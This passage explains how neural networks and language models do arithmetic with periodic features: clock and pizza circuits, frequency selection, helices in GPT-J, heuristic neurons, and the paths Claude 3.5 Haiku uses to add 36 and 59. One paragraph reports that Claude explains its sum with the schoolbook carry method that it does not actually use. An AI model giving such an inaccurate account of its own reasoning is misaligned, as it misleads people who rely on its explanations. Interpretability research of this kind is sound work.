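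The task doesn't favour one set of frequencies over another. Relabeling every number by multiplying it by 14, for example, keeps all the sums correct but turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. Before training, all 56 frequencies are therefore equally likely to end up in the network. Which ones do depends on the random starting weights and the random choice of training questions.

Networks can also differ in how they combine the wave for $a$ with the wave for $b$, and that depends mostly on their architecture.

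### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. Both kinds usually placed the numbers on circles, but they seemed to use the circles differently.

The "clock" is the angle-addition method that Nanda and colleagues described. The "pizza" averages the two points instead of adding their angles. With $\omega_k = 2\pi k/p$, the midpoint between $a$ and $b$ on circle $k$ is

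$$\cos\frac{\omega_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\omega_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\omega_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The direction of the midpoint depends on the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Four sums that equal 2 mod 7, at frequency 1, show how this works:

| Sum | Angle of midpoint | Distance from centre | Angle doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 51.4° | 1.00 | 102.9° |
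| 0 + 2 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 102.9° |
| 4 + 5 | 231.4° | 0.90 | 102.9° |
| 3 + 6 | 231.4° | 0.22 | 102.9° |

All four midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and doubling their angle gives 102.9 degrees, the position of 2 on the circle. Every answer has its own line, and the points closest to it form two opposite slices, which is where the name comes from.

To double the angle, the network can use absolute values, because

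$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

ReLU neurons produce absolute values easily, since $|x|$ is ReLU of $x$ plus ReLU of $-x$. The match is rough (at 22.5 degrees the left side is 0.54 and the right side 0.71), and the trained networks use a more elaborate version with more terms. The resulting score for a candidate $c$ is

$$\left|\cos\frac{\omega_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$$

which is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The pizza therefore has a weakness that the clock lacks. When $a$ and $b$ are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, as in 3 + 6, the midpoint is close to the centre and all the scores are small.

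Zhong and colleagues saw this weakness when they removed all but one circle from the embeddings of a constant-attention network. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for certain values of $a-b$. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. On each of three isolated circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

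A test called distance irrelevance is based on this difference. It divides how much the correct answer's score varies among questions with the same $a-b$ by how much it varies across all questions. A low value means that the score depends mainly on $a-b$, as in the pizza algorithm. The value was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

A companion test compares how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings. A pizza circuit uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the same small change to either one has the same effect. In a clock circuit, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other. The similarity of the two effects was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the other network.

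Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions to find out what determines which circuit a network learns. One-layer networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza circuit, and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock circuit, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock circuit. The researchers suggest that extra width makes the MLP more capable but does little for attention, which still gives each position a single weight.

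These results cover only networks with clean circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The embeddings of the others formed lines or more complicated curves, which were not analyzed in detail. But the criterion was strict because each of the four main directions of variation had to be almost a single pure wave. A network with two equally strong frequencies could fail just because the directions mixed them.

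### How different the two circuits are

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock doesn't occur in practice. They downloaded a clock and a pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues, grouped the MLP neurons by frequency and examined the input to each group. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc. Sums of two points on a circle fill a disc, but if attention had already added the angles, the points would lie on the circle.

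They trace the disc to the phases of the neurons. As in Gromov's formula, the input to a typical neuron is a wave in $a$ with phase $\varphi_1$ plus a wave in $b$ with phase $\varphi_2$. If $\varphi_1 = \varphi_2$ in every neuron, the inputs to a group of neurons depend only on the sum of the two points, which has two dimensions. If the two phases are independent, the inputs have four dimensions, one for each cosine and sine of $a$ and $b$. In hundreds of trained networks, the phases were nearly equal with either kind of attention. The phases were independent in networks without attention that received the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ side by side, with separate weights, and the scores in those networks hardly depend on $a-b$.

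Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that neither earlier test always separates the two kinds of attention. The two kinds are still not quite the same, since they differed clearly as groups on the test of small changes to the embeddings. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also received a wave in $a+b$, so attention had already done part of the multiplication. This fits the finding by Nanda and colleagues that two of their four attention heads form products. The clock networks seem to be pizza networks in which attention does some of the multiplication.

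### One algorithm behind both

In an earlier paper, McCracken and colleagues proposed that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, if a modulus is a product of numbers without common factors, the remainders after division by each of those numbers determine the remainder for the whole modulus. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so a sum that leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13 must be 10 mod 91.

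Waves can carry out this method exactly if the modulus has suitable factors. For numbers mod 91, a wave of frequency 13 has a period of 7 and represents the remainder mod 7, while a wave of frequency 7 represents the remainder mod 13. The prime 113 has no such factors, so its waves can only approximate the method. For example, a wave of frequency 14 has a period of about 8.07. A neuron that is active near the peaks of this wave responds to 0, 8, 16 and 24, and weakly to their neighbours. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset, because a true coset contains only numbers with exactly the same remainder. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and the correct answer is the one that fits every frequency.

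They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. With $m$ frequencies chosen at random for a modulus $n$, the correct answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 113$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, six frequencies are enough, and a modulus ten times as large needs at most eight. The bound is conservative, since the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network give a margin of 2.41.

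In experiments, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as the formula predicts, both in MLPs and in transformers with either kind of attention. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the inputs to the neurons with fitted waves in networks with one to four layers, accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. In transformers, the layers after the first also needed waves in $a+b$. For the modulus 66, networks learned frequencies that divide it exactly more often than others. One example is 11, whose wave records the remainder mod 6. This bias is possible because, unlike with a prime modulus, multiplying the numbers mod 66 by a constant can't turn every frequency into every other.

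There is good evidence that the networks consist of waves and that a handful of frequencies is enough. The evidence that they use the Chinese Remainder Theorem itself is weaker. Networks often learned only one frequency that divides the modulus, alongside others that don't, and McCracken and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the neurons of the two types. The abstract algorithm also includes both clocks and pizzas, so we can't use it to predict what a particular layer contains.

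It also doesn't explain why some networks use many more frequencies than they need. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use all $n/2$ frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

### How a frequency wins a neuron

He and colleagues studied an earlier question, how a single neuron comes to have only one frequency. Before training, a neuron's random weights are a mixture of waves at every frequency. Frequency $k$ has size $\alpha_k$ and phase $\varphi_k$ in the input weights, and size $\beta_k$ and phase $\psi_k$ in the output weights. In a trained neuron, the output phase is twice the input phase, so the important quantity is the mismatch $D_k = 2\varphi_k - \psi_k$. Early in training, these quantities change approximately as follows:

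$$\frac{d\alpha_k}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha_k\beta_k\cos D_k \qquad \frac{d\beta_k}{dt} = p\,\alpha_k^2\cos D_k$$

$$\frac{dD_k}{dt} = -p\left(4\beta_k + \frac{\alpha_k^2}{\beta_k}\right)\sin D_k$$

A wave grows fastest when its phases match. At a mismatch of 60 degrees it grows half as fast, and above 90 degrees it shrinks until the mismatch falls below 90. Larger waves also grow faster and, in general, align faster. No frequency appears in another's equations, so the frequencies don't suppress each other at this stage. The one with the best combination of starting size and phase becomes dominant. If all start at the same size, this is very probably the one with the smallest mismatch, as He and colleagues prove.

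Small advantages matter because growth accelerates. When the phases already match and $\alpha_k = \sqrt{2}\,\beta_k$, the equations reduce to $d\beta_k/dt = 2p\beta_k^2$, with the solution

$$\beta_k(t) = \frac{\beta_k(0)}{1 - 2p\,\beta_k(0)\,t}$$

Suppose the weights for one frequency start 10% larger than those for another. By the time the formula gives an infinite value for the larger weights, the smaller ones have grown only 11-fold. Real weights never become infinite, because the equations hold only while the weights are small.

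This analysis assumes that the neurons square their input and that the network trains on all possible questions. To see what happens without these assumptions, He and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 75% of the questions for addition mod 23, with strong weight decay. They divide the training into three stages.

In the first stage, the network memorised the training questions. It learned pairs that were present in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, before those present in only one. By the end of this stage, one frequency was strongest in each neuron, but noise at other frequencies remained. The network treats $a+b$ and $b+a$ alike, so it correctly answered test questions whose reversed form it had memorised and got all the others wrong. This gave a test accuracy of about 70%.

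In the second stage, the dominant waves kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and test loss fell sharply. The third stage began at about step 10,000, when the training loss was so low that weight decay was almost the only remaining influence on the weights. Weight decay slowly shrank them and removed the remaining noise, and test accuracy rose slowly toward 100%.

The race explains why a neuron ends up with one frequency, but not why a network ends up with five. The races in different neurons are independent, and the 512 neurons in He and colleagues' network for addition mod 23 together covered all 11 possible frequencies. Using more frequencies also lowers the loss for a given number of neurons. In idealised networks with 128 neurons of fixed strength, the average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and about $7 \times 10^{-15}$ with all 11. A network with a trainable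 embedding may use fewer frequencies because all its neurons share one embedding table, so a frequency that gets ahead there gains an advantage in every neuron.

### Recurrent networks and longer sums

Rangamani's network is recurrent, so it reads $a$, $b$ and the equals sign in turn, updating a single hidden state of 256 values. It has no attention mechanism to form products, yet after the equals sign its hidden state contains the cosine and sine of $\omega_k(a+b)$ at all six frequencies, with errors below 2%. The same six frequencies dominate the embeddings and the output weights, although the two are separate tables. Other training runs used six to eight frequencies.

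No single frequency is essential. Accuracy stayed above 99% when Rangamani removed any one frequency from the output weights. Removing three reduced it to 87.3%, removing four to 28.3%, and removing all six to chance.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, looked at sums of $k$ numbers mod $p$. Their networks have no trainable embedding, and each neuron raises the sum of its inputs to the power $k$, which produces the product of $k$ waves that a longer sum requires. They proved that with at least

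$$2^{2k-2}(p-1)$$

neurons, the solution with the largest possible margin has one frequency per neuron and uses every frequency. In each neuron, the input phases add up to the output phase, as in Gromov's formula for two numbers.

For addition mod 47, this width is 184 neurons for two numbers and 2,944 for four. It quadruples with each extra number, although the true minimum may be lower. When Li and colleagues trained a network of 2,944 neurons to add four numbers, almost every neuron had a single frequency and all 23 frequencies were about equally common. Grokking also became less pronounced when networks had more numbers to add.

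### Multiplication

Power and colleagues pointed out that multiplication modulo a prime is the same task as adding exponents. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes that the same Fourier features therefore apply to multiplication mod 113, with a cycle of 112 steps. The cycle follows the powers of 3, which are 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17 and so on. It does not include zero, because no power of 3 is zero mod 113.

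A researcher who took the Fourier transform with the numbers in ordinary order would miss these waves, because a wave over the exponents has exactly the same power at every nonzero frequency and so produces no spike.

With a composite modulus, multiplication no longer forms a group, because some multiplications can't be undone. For example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both equal 12 mod 15, so multiplication by 3 can't be undone. This is a problem for the usual wave method, which scores a candidate by multiplying the product by the candidate's inverse and checking whether the result is 1.

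*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a network solves modular multiplication by dividing the numbers into classes according to the largest factor they share with the modulus. Within each class, multiplication can be undone. Mod 15, for example, the class for the factor 3 contains 3, 6, 9 and 12. Multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged, so 6 acts as 1, and 3 is the inverse of 12 because 12 × 3 = 6. Repeated multiplication by 3 runs through the class in the order 3, 9, 12, 6 and then returns to 3, so the class forms a single cycle. Larger classes can need several cycles at once.

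They tested this on a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication mod 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11:

| Shared factor | Numbers in class | Main frequencies | Embedding variance explained | Score variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
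| 33 | 4 | – | – | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | – | – | 99.4% |

The last class contains only 0. The embeddings support the proposal well in the large classes, where a small share of the frequencies accounts for nearly all the variance. The evidence is weaker in the small classes, since four of seven frequencies is more than half. The scores fit less well than the embeddings. Their best fit is for a class of just two numbers, and in the largest class the waves leave almost 30% of the variance unexplained.

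One attention head also weights the two inputs in a pattern that follows the class boundaries, while the other three show finer patterns within classes. Chen and colleagues suggest that this head first identifies the class of the answer. They did not intervene on the network and stress that their evidence is only correlational. The evidence is limited to moduli that aren't divisible by a square greater than 1, because with a modulus such as 12, some classes have no equivalent of 1.

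### What a probe will find

A linear probe for $\cos(2\pi \cdot 14a/113)$ would work on the embeddings of Nanda and colleagues' transformer. A new probe trained for the same wave on Rangamani's network should fail on held-out numbers, because 14 is not among that network's six frequencies. The network's embedding still identifies $a$ exactly. Multiplying the angle at frequency 6 by 40 gives the angle at frequency 14, since 6 × 40 leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 113, but a linear probe can't multiply an angle.

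If each network uses five of 56 equally likely frequencies, a probe for any particular frequency will succeed in about 9% of networks, although all are equally accurate. The same probe will always succeed in a network that uses every frequency. A failed probe for one frequency is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use waves to solve the task. It is safer to find the frequencies with a Fourier transform first, or to probe the last hidden layer for the answer. The answer probe can succeed with any set of frequencies because the network's output weights are already a linear classifier for the answer.

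The circuit also affects how well a probe can read the sum. In a pizza circuit, the amplitude of the wave in $a+b$ varies with $a-b$. If a layer contained only this wave at one frequency, a linear regression could explain at most 81% of the variance in $\cos(\omega_k(a+b))$, compared with 100% in an ideal clock circuit. A circular probe would do better because it uses only the angle, which stays correct unless $a$ and $b$ are so close to opposite on the circle that the wave is lost in noise.

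## How language models add with periodic features

A network that learns only addition mod 113 can ignore size, because the answers lie on a circle where 112 + 1 is 0. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a language model needs the size of the sum as well as its last digit to answer 108 rather than 8 for 15 + 93. Its number vectors contain both kinds of information, and several groups of researchers have traced how the model uses them.

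### Long waves for size, short waves for the last digit

Zhou and colleagues finetuned GPT-2-XL to add two numbers, each up to 260, with questions worded in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93." The model then answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly. Every possible sum is a single token, so the model gives each number from 0 to 520 a score and answers with the highest-scoring number.

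To see how the answer develops, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output table to the hidden state of an earlier layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the resulting answers were mostly wrong but often within 10 of the right one, so the model evidently doesn't retrieve the sum in a single step.

They also applied the output table to the separate contributions of attention and the MLP in each layer. For 15 + 93, most MLPs raised the scores of numbers near 108. The MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. Nearly all the attention contributions depended on the remainder of the candidate answer and hardly at all on its size.

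A Fourier transform of these scores separates the two kinds of contribution. Long waves raise the scores of numbers of about the right size, and short waves, mainly with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raise the scores of numbers with the right remainder. Zhou and colleagues call these effects approximation and classification. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 barely distinguishes 108 from 107, because it falls by less than a ten-thousandth of its height over one step. A wave of period 2 puts 107 and 108 at opposite extremes. In this example, the five strongest waves together were enough to pick out 108.

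To test whether the model needs both long and short waves, they removed one or the other from the contributions of attention, the MLPs or both. The boundary between long and short was a period of about 10.

| Filtered part | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLPs | 5.9% | 27.1% |
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |

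The errors match the explanation. Without long waves in the MLPs, the answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. The answers were off by less than 6 when attention lacked short waves.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate the answer's size and attention mainly classifies it by remainder. The table supports the first claim better than the second. Removing short waves from attention alone leaves 78.4% accuracy, but removing them from the MLPs as well lowers it to 27.1%, so the MLPs must also contribute a good deal to classification.

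### Training without pretrained embeddings

The same architecture can learn addition without short waves, but less accurately. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from random starting weights, it reached 94.44% accuracy. Its embeddings and scores had no spikes at short periods, and many of its wrong answers were off by one.

The smaller GPT-2 reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained from random weights. When the researchers gave it fixed, pretrained number embeddings and trained the rest of the network from random weights, it reached 100% in all five runs. The embeddings help, but this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of their periodic features, because they also contain size and other information that random embeddings lack.

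Models without finetuning make the errors we would expect if their short waves were accurate and their long waves imprecise. With four worked examples, 93% of GPT-J's addition errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. Without examples, the figure was 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 87% for PaLM 2. The errors are the only evidence for those three closed models, because Zhou and colleagues couldn't examine their hidden states.

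### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without finetuning them. The models answered all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 with 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% accuracy, respectively.

They propose that the hidden state at the token for a number $a$ is approximately

$$\mathbf{h}_a = \mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{B}(a)^{\top}$$

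where $\mathbf{B}(a)$ lists nine values,

$$\mathbf{B}(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

and each column of the matrix $\mathbf{C}$ is the direction that holds one of them. With one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, a circle that moves along a line as $a$ increases. With four, all the circles share one line. The sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight of the nine values do any work.

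If the model adds the angles of 36 and 59 on each circle, as the small networks do for modular addition, it gets the angles of 95:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 342° |

The number 195 has the same four angles, because all the periods divide 100. Only the linear term distinguishes 95 from 195.

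Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly by judgment. GPT-J's vectors had Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, but the spike at 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. They included a period of 100 because of its strength and because people write numbers in base 10. They also limited the fit to numbers below 100, since the main direction of variation in GPT-J has a sharp break between 99 and 100.

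To find $\mathbf{C}$, they first used principal component analysis to reduce the hidden states to the 100 directions in which the states vary most. They then fitted $\mathbf{C}$ by linear regression from the nine values in $\mathbf{B}(a)$ to these reduced states and converted the result back to the full space.

### Replacing a hidden state with its fit

A good fit could still miss the part of the vector that the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore ran GPT-J on a different sum, $a' + b$, and replaced the hidden state at $a'$ with the fitted vector for $a$. They measured how much this raised the score of $a + b$, averaged over 100 pairs of questions. Using the real hidden state for $a$ instead gives a natural upper limit on this increase.

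They compared the helix with the first nine principal components, with the circles alone and with a polynomial of degree nine. They repeated the test on five other tasks. These are the results at the best layer:

| Task | Full state | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
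| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $1.5 \times a$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a \bmod 2$ | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the full effect and the nine principal components recover 73%. The principal components capture as much of the variation in the vectors as any nine directions can, so the helix does better because it keeps more of the variation that matters for the sum, despite capturing less overall. The polynomial recovers only 37%, so a smooth curve with the same number of terms isn't enough.

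Two further tests support the helix. When the researchers assigned the numbers to the vectors in random order, the fitted helix had no effect on the answer, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just any arrangement. Deleting the helix directions from the hidden state did about as much damage as deleting the whole state.

The helix does worse than the principal components at division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$. The equation is the most informative case because its answer is $a$, so a fit that captured everything the model stores about $a$ should do well there. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that number vectors probably contain structure beyond the helix. Other shapes are also possible. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compares several for numbers in GPT-J, Llama and Pythia, and most often finds the strongest evidence for a ribbon.

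### From two helices to an answer in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the equals sign. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a + b$. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Most of the network isn't needed for addition. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 copy the helices for the two inputs, five pass on the finished helix for the sum, and four do some of both. Eleven of the 28 MLPs accounted for 95% of the effect of all the MLPs. At some layers, a helix for $a + b$ fitted the hidden state at the equals sign better than 27 principal components did.

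The researchers also examined individual MLP neurons. About 1% of them were enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the questions while all the others stayed at their average values. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each of these neurons as

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t}\left(c_t\,t + \sum_{T} c_{T,t}\cos\frac{2\pi(t - d_{T,t})}{T}\right)$$

where $t$ stands for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ in turn, $T$ runs over the four periods, and the values of $c$ and $d$ are fitted separately for each neuron. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas kept about 75% of the performance. Up to layer 18, the neurons respond mainly to waves in $a$ and $b$. From layer 19, they respond mainly to waves in $a+b$.

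This account attributes the calculation to the MLPs, whereas Zhou and colleagues attributed the remainders mainly to attention. The two studies used different models and different measurements. In GPT-J, five late attention heads pass the finished helix on to the scores. In Zhou and colleagues' test, such a head would appear to be the source of short waves that an MLP had produced.

How the models compute the helix for the sum is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method the clock and suspect that the MLPs use the angle-addition identities, but they could not isolate that calculation. A pizza circuit would also produce waves in $a+b$, so their evidence supports a helix for the sum more strongly than it supports any particular way of computing one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect than in the other two models, and they suspect that Llama also uses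 other methods.

### Why a line is too imprecise

A model could in principle add using only the line and not the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997. Adding two positions on that line gave the right sum less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

The high R² is misleading because the numbers cover such a wide range. Their standard deviation is 28.9, so an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of

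$$28.9 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.997} \approx 1.6$$

Adding two positions with independent errors of this size gives a typical error of about 2.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding gives the right sum about 18% of the time.

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the conversion into scores rather than to forgotten carries. The final scores have a strong wave of period 10, which raises the scores of numbers 10 above or below the answer, and they also slope downward, which gives the smaller one a higher score. A forgotten carry would also make the answer 10 too low, but only if the units digits add up to 10 or more, and errors of −10 were not significantly more common in those questions.

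### Neurons with narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, started with the neurons and reached a different conclusion. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on all four basic operations. They argue that the models combine many narrow rules, which the paper calls a bag of heuristics, rather than following a general algorithm or memorising every sum.

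One example is how Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68. A neuron in layer 24 becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to a result with a certain remainder. Each of these neurons raises the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest.

In activation patching experiments, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation. The researchers took the top 200 neurons from each of 16 layers and compared the questions that activated each neuron with the questions a given rule would select. They counted a neuron as following the rule if the overlap was above 60%. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons followed at least one rule.

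That percentage depends on the list of rules, which the researchers drew up after looking at the neurons. Their experiments switching neurons off are better evidence. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on questions the rule covers, a larger drop than on other questions. They also switched off neurons chosen separately for each question, using only the rules that should apply to it. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

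The rules also explain some of the errors. On questions that Llama got wrong, the matching neurons together promoted the correct answer slightly less than on questions it got right, partly because a neuron that should respond to every even number, for example, may miss some. The errors don't come from a shortage of rules, since the questions Llama got wrong had more matching neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia through training. Its accuracy already depended on such neurons in the earliest version that could do arithmetic fairly well, and more of the final set appeared as training went on. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

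### Whether both accounts can hold

The two accounts of what happens inside the model are largely compatible. The helix describes the neurons' input vectors, and the rules describe when each neuron is active. For example, a neuron whose input is a wave of period 2 is active for even numbers and inactive for odd ones, which is one of the rules Nikankin and colleagues list. A neuron whose input comes from long waves in the result can be active over a single range, such as 150 to 180. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites both studies as evidence that general-purpose models represent numbers on several circles at once.

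The stronger claims do conflict, because neurons that together add angles for any pair of numbers form an algorithm, even if each covers only part of it, while a collection of unrelated shortcuts does not. The evidence from GPT-J falls between the two, since the wave formulas preserve most but not all of the neurons' performance. Kantamneni and Tegmark also point out that some of the Llama neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study don't resemble any they found in GPT-J.

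### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum while another computes its last digit. The researchers traced these paths by replacing the model's MLPs with an approximation made of more interpretable parts called features.

On the size path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate is off by 3, but numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer.

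This method doesn't need to carry a 1. The tens digits of 36 and 59 add up to only 8, but the size estimate rules out 85.

The same calculation with waves uses an exact wave of period 10 that peaks at 95 and an inexact wave of period 100 that peaks at 92:

| Candidate | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 92 | −0.31 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 94 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.80 |
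| **95** | **1.00** | **0.98** | **1.98** |
| 96 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.78 |
| 105 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.68 |

The correct answer scores highest even though the long wave peaks in the wrong place. The second-highest score belongs to 85, which would come first if the long wave peaked below 90. An imprecise estimate with an exact last digit therefore produces errors of 10, like most of GPT-J's errors.

Combining the estimate with an exact units digit also produces far fewer errors than using the estimate alone. The estimate from GPT-J's line has a typical error of 2.2, so rounding it gives the right sum about 18% of the time. If the units digit is exact, the estimate only has to be within 5 of the right sum, which happens about 97% of the time.

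The digit path needs an intermediate step that combines the 6 and the 9 before a feature can respond to the sum. Suppose a neuron at the equals sign receives one quantity that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second, and is active when their total is positive. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the four quantities add up to more than zero. The same four quantities make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must also be positive, and the neuron can't respond only to sums of 5.

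Anthropic tested the paths by suppressing features. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The paths are separate enough to disturb one at a time, but the exact result is hard to predict.

When Claude explains how it got the sum, it describes the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to make 15 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts written by people but had to develop its own way of doing the calculation. Its researchers caution that their tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Some of the features they found, such as one for sums that begin with 9, don't correspond to waves.

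### Months, weekdays and hours

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by calculating 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. The months form a circle in the model's hidden states, and a model that computed along this circle could go six steps from August to February without the conversion.

They searched for a small set of directions that holds one quantity, so that patching only those directions transfers that quantity to another question. The two inputs come together in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the question. Probes could not find a circle for the answer month at that point; it appeared only in layers 22 to 25.

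Patching between different tasks gave clearer evidence. When the researchers patched the directions for the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they patched from "six months after August" into an addition, it answered 14 or 114 in more than 60% of cases and never gave a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March and would be the same point on a circle of 12 months, but after patching they produced different numbers.

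One would expect answers such as 114 from circles whose periods all divide 100, since 14 and 114 have the same position on each. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds in these tasks because the sums are so small.

The two-step method also explains many of Llama's mistakes. For offsets of up to one full cycle, Llama answered 82% of questions about months correctly, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours, and most of its errors involved passing the end of the cycle. For 63% of the month questions it got wrong, patching activations from the question into an addition still produced the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October", so Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

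Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of its MLP, do most of this addition. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the model uses the same neurons to add months, weekdays and hours.

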